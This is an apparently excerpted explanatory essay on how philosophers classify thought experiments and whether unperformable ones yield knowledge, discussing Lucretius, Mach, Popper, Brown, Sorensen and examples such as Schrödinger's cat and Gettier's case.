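# How Thought Experiments Are Classified, and Whether Unperformable Ones Yield Knowledge

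## What is a thought experiment, and why is an unperformed one puzzling?

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation, works out what would happen, and draws a conclusion from the result. Physicists and philosophers use thought experiments most, but they also appear in economics, law, mathematics and theology. Galileo used them to argue about falling bodies, and Einstein relied on them in working out relativity. Philosophers of science have studied them closely since the 1980s, mainly because people seem to learn about the physical world from some of them without making any new observations.

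An old and short example comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who argues in *De Rerum Natura* (translated in 1916) that space has no limit in any direction. He asks the reader to suppose that space is finite, and that a traveller runs to its outermost edge and throws a spear straight ahead. If the spear flies on, there is room beyond the edge, and if something stops it, that obstacle must be beyond the edge. Either way, the traveller was not standing at the end of space. Lucretius adds that moving the edge farther out does not help, because he will ask the same question there.

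The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses the spear example to illustrate the usual stages of a thought experiment. The thinker imagines a situation, called the *scenario* (a traveller with a spear at the edge of space), lets it run or does something in it (the throw), sees what happens (the spear goes on or stops), and draws a conclusion (space is infinite).

Lucretius goes wrong in the last step of his argument. The spear supports, at most, the claim that space has no edge. To conclude that space is infinite, he also needed the premise that whatever is finite has an edge, which is false. A hoop has a definite length, yet an ant walking around it never comes to an end. Space could be like the hoop but in three dimensions, with a finite volume and no edge. A spear thrown in such a space would meet no wall, and if it flew far enough it could come back toward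 the thrower from behind. Lucretius had little chance of noticing the false premise, since mathematicians worked out how a whole space could be finite and edgeless only long after his time. He also simply insists that the reader pick one of his two options, when perhaps the spear would stop because there was nowhere further to go, with no obstacle in its way.

### The name, and Mach's method of variation

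The practice is much older than the name. Bokulich and Frappier, in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, treat Lucretius's spear as a modification of a case from the fourth century BC, in which the Greek thinker Archytas imagined a hand at the edge of the universe. Stuart, Fehige and Brown report in *Thought Experiments* that the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted introduced the term to philosophy in 1811. He meant his word, *Tankeexperiment*, to describe something in the work of Immanuel Kant. According to Helms (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Kierkegaard, Ørsted's model was the geometer who draws a triangle by strict rules. The pencil lines are particular and imperfect, but the rules of construction connect them to something general.

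Many writers have instead credited the word to the Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. Stuart and Fehige, in *Motivating the History of the Philosophy of Thought Experiments*, call this a mistake and say it persisted well into the 1990s. The mistake is understandable because Mach published a paper called "Über Gedankenexperimente" in 1896–97 and later reworked it for a book, and the German term spread with his philosophy, as Buzzoni (2017) recounts in *Pierre Duhem and Ernst Mach on Thought Experiments*.

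Mach thought that experimenting comes naturally to people. In the English edition of his essay, Mach and Hiebert's *On Thought Experiments* (1976), he describes a small child who is surprised by its own shadow and then moves about to find out how the shadow behaves. The child changes one thing and watches what else changes. Mach called this the method of variation, and held that real and imagined experiments share it. Margherita Arcangeli, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy's *On Thought Experiments* (2018), sets it out as four steps:

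1. Select and isolate the features that will act as variables.
2. Manipulate them, so that they interact.
3. Observe what happens as a consequence.
4. Interpret the result in the light of a theory.

The laboratory experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley ran in the 1880s fits this description easily. They wanted to know whether the Earth's motion through a supposed "aether" affected the speed of light, so they varied the direction in which the light travelled. They mounted their apparatus on a stone floating in mercury, which let them turn it smoothly, and watched for a shift in the pattern that two beams of light made when they met. Then they compared what they saw with what the aether theory predicted. Lucretius's spear fits too, though less neatly. He varies what lies in front of the traveller, has the traveller throw the spear, notes where it ends up in each case, and interprets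 the outcome as a fact about space.

The two cases differ most at step 3. Michelson and Morley were surprised by their apparatus, because the shift they expected did not appear. Nothing outside Lucretius's head could have surprised him in that way. On Mach's account, as Buzzoni describes it, the experimenter in a real experiment varies natural circumstances, while the thinker in a thought experiment varies representations of them. Philosophers' disagreement is in large part about whether "observe" still means anything in the second case.

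### Neighbours and definitions

Thought experiments are easy to confuse with some other activities that involve imagination. An engineer who pictures a test rig before building it is planning an experiment and expects to get the result from the rig, whereas someone conducting a thought experiment expects to get the result from imagining the experiment. The same scenario can serve both purposes, and nearly every real experiment begins as an imagined one.

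Counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would be so if something else were so, is a wider category than thought experiments, though some philosophers use "thought experiment" for all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too broad, because a thought experiment seems to require something palpable that the thinker in some sense sees or feels happen. "If interest rates had been higher, fewer people would have borrowed" is counterfactual but involves nothing palpable. The boundary is not sharp. Lucretius also argues that if space had a floor, all matter would by now have sunk into a heap at the bottom, and a reader could count this as a thought experiment or as only counterfactual reasoning.

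A computer simulation, in the narrow sense, is a program that models a system and works out its behaviour by an algorithm. Mach's four steps describe simulations quite well, and Arcangeli discusses them as "numerical experiments". But a machine calculates what happens in a simulation, while a person has to imagine what happens in a thought experiment. Some researchers expect simulations to replace thought experiments altogether. Arcangeli argues against this, partly because imagination has a role in thought experiments that it does not have in running a program.

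Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of a thought experiment. Bokulich and Frappier note that thought experiments have variously seemed to be experiments, arguments, mental models, props for the imagination, and mere "intuition pumps", Daniel Dennett's name for stories that draw out a gut response. Two proposals illustrate the disagreement.

In *Precis of Thought Experiments*, Roy Sorensen calls thought experiments a limiting case of experiment. A thought experiment is what remains of an ordinary experiment when the part where somebody carries it out dwindles away and the rest (the design, the ordering of data, the link between hypothesis and test) is elaborated. Tamar Gendler instead defines what it is to *perform* a thought experiment. According to Stuart's *Thought Experiments* (2020), she requires that the thinker reason about a particular set of circumstances using the imagination,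 that the purpose be to confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis or theory, and that the imagined circumstances be more specific than the conclusion. The spear example meets all three conditions, since the thinker imagines one traveller making one throw to support a claim about the whole of space.

Gendler's version is more exact, but this exposes it to counterexamples. Stuart points to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one as they rotted. The story raises the question of whether it is still the same ship and leaves it open, so it confirms nothing, yet it is a standard example of a thought experiment. Other thought experiments only illustrate a theory that the audience already accepts. The ship fits Sorensen's account better, because he treats every thought experiment as a paradox, a set of claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true.

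Sorensen holds that thought experiments evolved out of ordinary experiments. Helms objects that philosophers were using them long before modern science existed, with examples in Plato and even earlier in Zeno. Lucretius certainly had no laboratory tradition to adapt either. These examples count against Sorensen's account of where thought experiments came from, but less against his claim about what they are, since two practices can resemble each other without one descending from the other.

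McComb (2020), in *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning*, gives up on sharply defining thought experiments. He thinks they share features in various combinations, as members of a family do, but that no one feature, not even imagining, is common to all of them. The claim about imagining is hard to accept, but his advice to work from examples is sound, and it agrees with the recommendation of Stuart and colleagues to start with as broad a notion as possible. The loose description at the start of this section, of an imagined situation, a result and a conclusion, is enough to work with.

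### Where the justification comes from

A belief is *empirical* if its justification rests on observation or experiment, like the belief that copper conducts electricity. It is *a priori* if it can be justified without relying on experience in that way, like the belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Most people would call beliefs about nature empirical. Gendler, in *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), specifies that the puzzle concerns beliefs about *contingent* features of the natural world, meaning those that could have been otherwise. Nobody can discover these features just from the meanings of words.

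Now consider someone who performs a thought experiment and gets it right. Three claims about her look true.

1. She makes no new observation while performing it.
2. She comes away with a new belief about a contingent feature of nature, and the thought experiment justifies it.
3. Only observation can justify beliefs about contingent features of nature.

These do not strictly contradict one another, because observations she made years ago could justify her belief. John Norton's answer is roughly this, since he holds that a thought experiment is an argument that rearranges or extends what the thinker already knew. Mach gives a different version, appealing to "instinctive knowledge" stored up from past experience. But we then need to explain why she did not already hold the belief, and why it took an imaginary scenario to produce it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn asked how a thinker "relying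 exclusively upon familiar data" could arrive at new knowledge of nature.

If her old observations are not enough, however, claim 3 is false and some knowledge of nature is a priori. James Robert Brown accepts this for a small class of cases. He must therefore explain how a mind could acquire such knowledge and why anyone should trust it.

A sceptic will reject claim 2. As Sorensen describes the suspicion, a person sits down ignorant in an armchair, shuts out the evidence of the senses, and gets up with the answer. The sceptic accepts that this may help someone *discover* an idea, as a dream might, but denies that it helps *justify* the idea. Sorensen replies that scientists have accepted a variety of thought experiments as proof, and that some of these settle empirical questions, so they cannot work merely by unpacking definitions. The reply has some force, but scientists' acceptance is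 weaker evidence than he takes it to be. The spear thought experiment is also persuasive, even though its conclusion does not follow. And where observation later confirmed a conclusion, it is hard to tell how much of the scientists' confidence came from the thought experiment and how much from the observation.

Many thought experiments in physics raise a further difficulty because they involve *idealization*, the deliberate removal of a real feature from the scenario. For example, a physicist may reason about a ball on a frictionless plane. No such plane exists, so she has to explain both how she knows what the ball would do and how that relates to real balls on real planes.

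This is why it matters whether anyone can perform the experiment. If someone can, they can resolve doubts about the conclusion by running it, though this leaves open whether the belief was justified beforehand. Some philosophers trust thought experiments in science because a physical experiment can check them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this plainly false as a general claim, since no laboratory can produce a frictionless plane or a universe empty of all matter. In those cases, the justification has to come from the reasoning itself, from what the thinker already knew, or from some other observation that bears indirectly on the conclusion.

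People who classify thought experiments are often answering different questions. Four worth distinguishing are what the thought experiment is for, whether anyone can carry it out, whether any observation can support or refute its conclusion, and whether it justifies that conclusion.

Lucretius meant the spear both to attack the idea that space has an edge (a destructive use) and to support the idea that space is infinite (a constructive one). Nobody can perform the experiment, and if he was right that space has no edge, there is nowhere to throw the spear from. Astronomers can still gather evidence about his conclusion by measuring the curvature of space, which bears on whether space closes up on itself as a hoop does. The spear gives a fair reason to doubt that space has an edge but a poor reason to believe that it is infinite. Performing the experiment would not have repaired the second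 inference, because a spear would also fly on unhindered for as long as anyone watched in a finite space without an edge, provided the space was large enough.

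## What makes a thought experiment destructive or constructive?

The most familiar way to sort thought experiments is by whether they count against a theory or in its favour. The philosopher of science Karl Popper set out one version in a 1959 appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He distinguished three uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as heuristic (to illustrate a theory), critical (against a theory) and apologetic (in favour of one, from the older sense of "apology" as a formal defence). His model of the critical use was Galileo's argument about falling bodies. For the heuristic use, he described someone cutting a piece of gold into ever smaller parts until it can't be cut further. This explains what "atom" means but gives no reason to believe in atoms.

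Popper thought that using thought experiments to criticize a theory was clearly legitimate. A critic only has to show that the theory's author overlooked a possibility, and one imagined case can be enough for that. Defending a theory this way is harder, because a theory that survives one imagined case may still fail in the next. Popper also held that when someone argues from an imagined case, its simplifications must be concessions to the opponent, or at least acceptable to the opponent. He thought the leading defenders of quantum theory had argued less carefully than this rule requires.

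### Popper and the box of light

One of the defences that troubled him concerned a thought experiment Einstein proposed in 1930 to get around the uncertainty relation for energy and time. Under this relation, the uncertainty in a process's energy multiplied by the uncertainty in its timing cannot fall below roughly *h*, a tiny fixed number called Planck's constant. Einstein imagined a box of light hanging from a spring balance. A clock inside briefly opens a shutter to let out one photon, a single particle of light, and records the time of escape. Weighing the box before and after gives the lost mass, which E = mc² converts into energy. Nothing seems to limit the precision of either the time or the energy.

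Niels Bohr answered with Einstein's own general theory of relativity, in which a clock runs more slowly the lower it sits in a gravitational field. Writing *g* for the strength of gravity and Δ for the uncertainty in a quantity, his reply goes roughly like this:

1. Reading the height of the box to within Δq leaves its momentum uncertain by at least about h/Δq.
2. To detect a missing mass as small as Δm, the weighing must last for a time T long enough that the momentum gravity gives to that mass, gΔmT, exceeds this uncertainty. So gΔmT > h/Δq.
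3. Because the height of the box is uncertain by Δq, the clock's reading after time T is uncertain by ΔT = gΔqT/c².
4. Combining these gives ΔT > h/(Δmc²), and since Δmc² is the uncertainty in energy, ΔE, it follows that ΔE × ΔT > h.

Popper objected to the use of general relativity in step 3. Newton's theory of gravity predicts no such effect on clocks, so if defending quantum theory against the box requires general relativity, quantum theory would seem to contradict Newton's theory. Popper found this very strange, and he held that a defender should not bring in a second theory to rescue the first from a critical thought experiment.

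As a general rule this is too strict. Einstein's scenario already relies on relativity to convert mass into energy, and it assumes that energy has weight. A physicist who grants both can derive the effect of gravity on clocks from the conservation of energy. So Bohr used little that Einstein had not already accepted, and his defence looks legitimate by Popper's rule about concessions.

Critical thought experiments, which Popper approved of, can also go wrong. In 1934 he proposed one against the uncertainty relations, and he later admitted that it rested on a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers his whole case very limited, because he discusses only quantum physics and says little about how we learn from critical thought experiments.

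### Three ways to damage a theory

In *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991), Brown gives a finer scheme. He mainly divides thought experiments into destructive ones, which correspond to Popper's critical use, and constructive ones. A small class, which he calls platonic, belongs to both.

The simplest way to damage a theory is to derive a contradiction from it. Galileo tried this on Aristotle's account of falling bodies, which seemed to imply that a cannonball with a musket ball tied to it would fall both faster and slower than the cannonball alone. If such a derivation works, the theory is false whatever else anyone believes. Thought experiments rarely derive a contradiction from the theory alone, though, because the scenario usually adds an assumption that the theory's defender could reject.

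Erwin Schrödinger's cat, from 1935, shows a theory in conflict with something else that people firmly believe. Schrödinger imagined a cat shut in a steel chamber with a Geiger counter and a trace of radioactive material, so little that there is an even chance that an atom decays within an hour. If one does, the counter releases a hammer that breaks a flask of hydrocyanic acid, and the cat dies.

Quantum theory represents a physical system by a mathematical state, and its rule for how states change over time is linear. This means that if one starting state leads to outcome A and another leads to outcome B, a combination of the two starting states leads to the same combination of A and B. In the chamber, an undecayed atom leads to a living cat and a decayed atom to a dead one. After an hour the radioactive material is in an equal combination of "undecayed" and "decayed", so the state of the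 whole chamber is

(1/√2) (|undecayed⟩|alive⟩ + |decayed⟩|dead⟩).

Squaring the coefficient 1/√2 gives a probability of one half that someone who opens the chamber will find the cat alive, and the same probability of finding it dead. Before anyone looks, the formula includes both the living and the dead cat, which Schrödinger described as "mixed or smeared out in equal parts".

Quantum theory describes Schrödinger's cat as smeared between alive and dead, which conflicts with the belief of nearly everyone that a cat is either alive or dead at any moment, whether or not anyone is looking. The description does not contradict itself, so how much the thought experiment damages the theory depends on how firmly one holds that belief and how one interprets the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Schrödinger's target to be quantum theory as Bohr interpreted it. But Bohr held that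 physicists have to describe measuring instruments in ordinary classical terms, and a Geiger counter is a measuring instrument, so a follower of Bohr can deny that the smearing reaches the cat. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation instead accept the description as it stands and give up the belief that only one of the outcomes happens. Someone whose theory contradicts itself cannot defend it in either of these ways.

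A thought experiment can also undermine a premise. Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 example concerns the argument that abortion is wrong because it kills a fetus, a fetus is an innocent person, and every innocent person has a right to life. She asks the reader to imagine that a society of music lovers breaks in at night and connects the sleeping reader to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he stays connected for nine months. The music lovers could give the same argument against unhooking him, and most people do not find it convincing. According to Thomson, the argument confuses a right to life with a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. Someone could accept this and still oppose abortion for another reason, so the thought experiment can defeat the argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

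### Three ways to support one

Newton's cannonball is the most modest kind of constructive thought experiment, because it illustrates a result that a calculation would also give. Newton imagined a cannon on a very high mountain, firing horizontally with more and more powder, so that each ball lands farther away than the last. Without air resistance, a ball near the Earth's surface drops about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves 4.9 metres below a horizontal line over about 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore keeps falling without getting closer to the ground, and it circles the Earth repeatedly unless something stops it.

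The Moon also falls around the Earth, but it is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the cannonball. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so in one second the Moon falls about 1/3,600 as far, or about 1.4 millimetres. The cannonball helps the reader see that orbiting is a kind of falling, but it adds no evidence for these figures.

Brown calls a thought experiment *mediative* if it starts from a worked-out theory and helps someone draw or accept one of the theory's consequences. The cannonball is one example. Brown's own example is Maxwell's demon, a tiny imagined doorkeeper who sorts fast molecules from slow ones. The demon makes it easier to accept that, if heat is only the motion of molecules, it could pass from a cold gas to a hot one.

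In a *direct* thought experiment, the thinker starts from a result that nobody would dispute and arrives at a theory. Brown's standard example, as Grundmann explains in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments* (2015), comes from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin. A uniform chain lies over a wedge with two frictionless slopes of different lengths that meet at the top. It is hard to say whether the chain will slide. Stevin imagined joining its ends with more chain hanging underneath to make a loop. If the loop started to slide, each link would take the place of the one ahead of it, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the sliding would never stop. Nobody expects that, so the loop must stay still. The hanging part is symmetrical and pulls equally on both ends, so the original chain must stay still without it.

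A law follows from this. The weight of chain on each slope is proportional to the slope's length, so two weights balance when they are in the same proportion as the lengths of the slopes they lie on. Two kilograms on a two-metre slope balance one kilogram on a one-metre slope of the same height.

Brown calls a thought experiment *conjectural* when the thinker first establishes what would happen in the scenario and then proposes a theory to explain it. This extra step can go wrong because someone can accept the result but prefer a different explanation. Brown's example is Newton's argument for absolute space, where someone can also deny the result.

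### Newton's bucket and spheres, and Mach's reply

Newton hung a bucket of water from a rope, twisted the rope tightly and let go. At first the bucket spun while the water stayed nearly still, with a flat surface. The water gradually picked up the motion until it turned with the bucket, and by then its surface was hollow, low in the middle and high at the sides. The surface was flat when the water was moving fastest relative to the bucket and hollow when it was not moving relative to the bucket at all, so motion relative to the bucket cannot be what makes the water climb the sides.

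In modern terms, the surface of water turning at a rate ω is ω²r²/2g higher at a distance r from the centre than at the centre itself. In a bucket with a radius of 15 centimetres, turning once a second, the water at the side stands about four and a half centimetres above the middle. This raises the question of what ω is measured against, and Newton's answer was absolute space, which exists and stays at rest whether or not it contains anything.

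So far this is a real experiment, and Newton reported having done it. It cannot settle the question, since the water also turns relative to the room, the Earth and the stars. In his second case, Newton removed all of these by imagining two spheres joined by a cord in otherwise empty space. If the spheres revolve around their common centre, they pull the cord tight, and an observer could calculate how fast they are turning from the tension (for two spheres of mass m on a cord of length L, it is mω²L/2). The observer could also find the direction by pushing on opposite sides of the two spheres, which would raise the tension if the push sped them up and lower it if the push slowed them down. Since there is no other body for the spheres to turn relative to, Newton concluded that they turn relative to space itself.

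Someone can accept that the cord between Newton's spheres would be under tension but reject his explanation, which relies on absolute space. Physicists later found that they could explain the tension by assuming there is a fact about whether a body is accelerating, which includes turning, without assuming there is a fact about how fast it is moving through space.

Mach went further and denied the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the tension in the cord would draw the two spheres together. In otherwise empty space, they would have nothing to revolve relative to, so nothing would hold them apart. He also argued that water in a stationary bucket would climb the sides if a very thick, massive ring rotated around it. On this view, water climbs when it turns relative to large masses, and the sides of Newton's bucket were too light to have any visible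 effect.

Mach was more cautious than this in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), where he wrote that nobody is competent to say what would happen if the sides of the bucket were several leagues thick. The cautious version weakens Newton's argument almost as much, because that argument depends on our knowing about the tension in the cord, and every rotating body anyone has observed was surrounded by stars.

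Later physics gave each of them some support. In 1918 the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring calculated from general relativity that a massive rotating shell would slightly drag what is inside it, and in 2011 the Gravity Probe B satellite team reported measuring a related effect of the spinning Earth. But general relativity also allows a body to rotate, with all the usual effects, in otherwise empty space, which is much closer to Newton's spheres than to Mach's.

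### Counter thought experiments

Mach's reply is a *counter thought experiment*, a rival version of the same scenario with a different outcome. These are a fourth kind of destructive thought experiment, and Brown added a chapter on them in his second edition.

A well-known pair of thought experiments in the philosophy of mind concerns Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has only ever seen black, white and grey. In Frank Jackson's version, she sees a red tomato for the first time and seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. In Daniel Dennett's version, someone shows her a bright blue banana instead. She realises at once that this is a trick, because she knows bananas are yellow and her complete physical knowledge lets her recognise what blue does to her. If Dennett is right about what Mary would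 do, she learns nothing from the tomato either.

A counter thought experiment seems to need at least a reason to think that the first thinker was guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the task sound too easy when it compares one to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which only has to raise a reasonable doubt, and adds that it need not be very plausible. Merely asserting that the water would turn green would give Newton no reason to doubt his result. Mach doubted that Newton was in a position to know his result because all the evidence came from a universe full of matter. Dennett also had a reason for doubt, because it is very hard to imagine knowing *everything* physical about colour, and readers may be picturing someone who merely knows a great deal.

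### Does the label belong to the thought experiment or to its use?

John Norton challenged Brown's scheme in *Seeing the laws of nature* (1993). Anyone who shares Norton's general view that thought experiments are arguments will doubt that these categories mark out anything special. Deriving a contradiction is an ordinary form of argument, a mediative thought experiment looks like a deduction with a picture attached, and a conjectural one looks like an inference to the best explanation. Counter thought experiments can be treated as arguments too, even though Brown holds that they question what happens in the scenario and leave the premises alone. "The cord would be tight" can be written as a premise, and Mach can then be said to have denied it. On this view, the categories could still be useful for sorting arguments, but they would not tell us what sets thought experiments apart from other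 arguments.

Brown calls a thought experiment platonic if it refutes an old theory and establishes a new one at the same time, as he believes Galileo's did. Grundmann reports Darrell Rowbottom's objection that whether a direct thought experiment is also platonic depends only on whether somebody already held a conflicting theory.

Stevin's chain is awkward to classify. Grundmann presents it as a case with no earlier theory, but a thirteenth-century treatise attributed to Jordanus de Nemore already contained the correct law, and Pappus of Alexandria had given an incorrect one in the fourth century. If Pappus's law counts as an earlier theory, Stevin refuted an old theory while establishing a better one, which would make his thought experiment platonic even though the chain and the reasoning are the same. This matters because Brown believes that platonic thought experiments give us a priori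 knowledge of laws of nature, and it would be odd if the source of Stevin's knowledge depended on what Pappus had written twelve centuries earlier.

Another, more general reason to classify the *uses* of thought experiments instead of the thought experiments themselves is that one thought experiment can have several uses. Schrödinger meant his cat to show that something was badly wrong with the usual understanding of quantum theory, and lecturers now use it to explain what the theory implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Thomson's violinist once as a destructive thought experiment and later as a constructive one, for showing that abortion could be permissible even if a fetus has a right to life. Both classifications are correct because the scenario does both.

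Even a thought experiment with a clear purpose can come to serve the opposite one when people's beliefs change. Aristotle argued against the existence of a void, or empty space, by imagining a body set moving in one. No place in a void differs from any other, so nothing would make the body stop in one place instead of another, and it would go on forever unless something stronger got in its way. Aristotle thought this absurd, partly because he believed the universe was finite and had no room for endless motion in a straight line, so he concluded that there is no void. A modern physicist can reach the same result by the same steps without finding it absurd, since it is very nearly Newton's first law of motion. Newton and Mach disagreed about what would happen to the spheres, but Aristotle and the physicist disagree only about whether the result they both reach could be true.

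Brown's categories survive this objection if we read them as describing how a person uses a scenario on a particular occasion. Sheldon Krimsky held a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that an imaginary experiment "should be judged on its specific purpose", and concludes from this that the thinker's intention matters when deciding a thought experiment's type.

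However, the intention behind a thought experiment does not settle what it achieves. In 1686, Leibniz wanted to show that Descartes was wrong to measure a moving body's force by its size times its speed. He compared a one-pound body that falls four feet with a four-pound body that falls one foot. Lifting one pound four feet takes as much effort as lifting four pounds one foot, so he reasoned that the two bodies must gain the same force in falling. But speed increases with the square root of the distance fallen, so the light body lands twice as fast. Descartes's measure gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the light body and 4 × 1 = 4 for the heavy one, while multiplying the weight by the *square* of the speed gives 4 for both.

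Leibniz's purpose was destructive, but his argument largely failed as an attack. Descartes had used his measure mainly for collisions, and physicists later found that collisions do conserve it once direction is included as well as speed. They call the resulting quantity momentum. The scenario worked much better as support for Leibniz's own measure, which is twice what physicists now call kinetic energy.

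## Can thought experiments be sorted by logical form or by what they are used for?

Leibniz's thought experiment achieved something other than what he intended, so purpose can be a poor basis for classification. One alternative is to classify thought experiments by their reasoning alone. Sorensen argues that any thought experiment can be rewritten as one of two kinds of refutation, which he named in his 1992 book. A *necessity refuter* attacks a theory for ruling out something possible, and a *possibility refuter* attacks a theory for allowing something impossible.

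### Sorensen's two patterns

Sorensen wrote both patterns in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In its symbols, □A means A is necessarily true, ◇A means A is possible, and A □→ B means if A were true, B would be true. The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

A famous 1963 case by the philosopher Edmund Gettier works well as a necessity refuter. Gettier was arguing against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He imagined that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was justified, but it was true only by luck, and few people would say that he knew it.

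Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out Sorensen's pattern as five premises. Gettier's case fits them like this:

| Premise | In words | Gettier's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. S | The theory is true. | Knowledge is justified true belief. |
| 2. S → □I | If the theory is true, then I is necessarily true. | If so, then necessarily anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge. |
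| 3. (I ∧ C) □→ W | If I were true and the scenario C came about, W would be true. | If that were so and Smith were in his situation, he would know something by sheer luck. |
| 4. ¬◇W | W is impossible. | Nobody can know something by sheer luck. |
| 5. ◇C | The scenario is possible. | Someone could be in Smith's situation. |

Premises 1 and 2 imply that I is necessary, so I is true in every possible situation. By premise 5, C happens in at least one of those situations, and by premise 3, W would then be true too. W is therefore possible, which contradicts premise 4. Gettier resolves the contradiction by rejecting premise 1.

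Premise 5, which Sorensen calls "content possibility", is easy to overlook here because anyone could arrange Gettier's scenario with two job applicants and twenty coins. But the premise requires only that the scenario be possible, not that anyone be able to bring it about. The symbol ◇ also doesn't specify the kind of possibility, and a scenario can be free of contradiction and still break a law of nature.

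For the possibility refuter, Sorensen, in *Sorensen's Reply to Bunzl and Feldman*, repeats an example from his book:

1. S: More than one god exists.
2. S → ◇I: If so, two all-powerful beings could exist together, because gods are perfect and perfection includes unlimited power.
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W: If two such beings existed and had a shoving match, an irresistible force would meet an immovable object.
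4. ¬◇W: An irresistible force cannot meet an immovable object.
5. ◇I → ◇(I ∧ C): If two such beings could exist, they could have a shoving match.

Premise 5 now has to connect I with C, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. A coin can land heads or tails, for example, but not both at once. The argument is not very strong against actual polytheists. A worshipper of Zeus would reject premise 2, since Zeus was never all-powerful, and someone else could reject premise 5 by arguing that perfect beings would never shove each other.

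If a possibility refuter succeeds, its own scenario cannot happen. Sorensen has to conclude that the shoving match is impossible to conclude that the two beings could not exist together. A necessity refuter fails if its scenario is impossible, so "that could never happen" is a good objection to necessity refuters but not to possibility refuters.

Sorensen claimed that each set of five premises is inconsistent but did not prove it, and Mulder and Muller found a gap. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the situations most like ours in which A is true. It also holds automatically if every situation in which A is true is too unlike ours to count. If C is possible but only in situations that remote, premise 3 is automatically true, W need not be possible, and all five premises can be true together. An extra premise closes the gap: if A is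 possible, and B would be true if A were, then B is possible. Mulder and Muller find this premise plausible and cannot imagine anyone arguing against it, so adding it does little damage to Sorensen's account.

The patterns are most useful for classifying replies to a thought experiment, which Richard (2021) does premise by premise in *Le statut des expériences de pensée en philosophie*. Rejecting premise 1 means accepting the refutation. A defender of the theory can reject premise 2 if the critic has misread what the theory implies, for example by confusing "necessarily, if P then Q" with "if P, then necessarily Q". Richard treats Bohr's answer to Einstein's box of light as a rejection of premise 3, because Bohr denied that the apparatus would do what Einstein said. Aristotle's argument against the void fits the possibility refuter. A modern physicist rejects premise 4 of that argument, since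 a body that moves forever no longer seems absurd.

### Is the modal logic necessary?

The philosophers Martin Bunzl and Richard Feldman both thought these patterns too elaborate. In *Bunzl on Sorensen's Thought Experiments*, Bunzl points out that Sorensen meant his analysis to cover ordinary experiments too, and most of those only check simple predictions. He suggests a simpler pattern, in which a universal claim, combined with background assumptions and the details of a case, leads to a consequence that nobody can accept. Sorensen reports that Feldman thought some thought experiments were simply counterexamples. Gettier's case would then need only two premises. The first is that if knowledge is justified true belief, Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The second is that Smith does not know this.

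Sorensen agreed that thought experiments can be given other logical forms, since any argument has indefinitely many. He offered his scheme as a convention, like a system for naming species. Only a thought experiment that fitted neither pattern would threaten it. This makes the scheme hard to refute but less informative about thought experiments, because almost anything will fit if an interpreter may add as much structure as a pattern needs.

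Feldman found a counterexample to Sorensen's claim that every thought experiment is a paradox made of plausible premises. Philosophers use thought experiments to refute "knowledge is true belief", even though they don't find that claim plausible to begin with. Sorensen conceded the point and now requires only that the thinker intend each premise to be plausible to a real or hypothetical believer in the theory.

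A better reason than convenience for using the modal symbols is that Smith does not exist. Nobody can refute "everyone in this village owns a car" by imagining a villager without one. Gettier's imaginary Smith is a problem for the theory of knowledge only because the theory covers everyone who *could* exist, and the □ in premise 2 and the ◇ in premise 5 make this explicit. Bunzl's plainer version works because definitions and laws of nature usually have this wider reach, but it relies on the same modal claim without stating it. He is right about ordinary experiments, where the issue doesn't arise because whatever happened in the laboratory was obviously possible.

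A shorter pattern can keep the modal part. In *Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Geddes describes Anna-Sara Malmgren's view that a verdict on a scenario is a judgement about what is possible. For Gettier's case, the judgement would be that someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge. This judgement contradicts the theory without the need for premises 3 and 4.

Thought experiments that refute nothing, such as Newton's cannonball, which helps people understand a theory, are harder to fit into Sorensen's classification. In his summary of the book, Sorensen replies that refutation is only the "official aim", and that a thinker can pursue other aims indirectly, much as a speaker can hint at things without stating them. But then we can no longer tell from a thought experiment's logical form why someone used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links proposals like Sorensen's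 to the question of when two thought experiments are the same. Logical form can't settle that question either, because all thought experiments with the same form would count as one, leaving only two.

### Evidence, discovery and real experiments

The *instrumentality* of a thought experiment is what it is used for, which affects how we should judge it. Bunzl (1996), in *The logic of thought experiments*, argues that a thought experiment is reliable or unreliable only relative to a goal, and that producing knowledge is the goal only in quite limited circumstances.

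It is not always obvious whether someone is offering a thought experiment as evidence. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity opens with a magnet and a conductor, such as a loop of wire. Moving the magnet towards the wire produces the same current as moving the wire towards the magnet at the same speed, but the electromagnetic theory of the time explained the two currents differently. In his comments on Sorensen, Bunzl calls this an illustration of a well-known oddity, and thinks the paper's argument depends on the mathematics that comes later. The example adds no new evidence about currents, which physicists had studied since the 1830s, but it is more than an illustration because it gives a reason to be dissatisfied with the theory.

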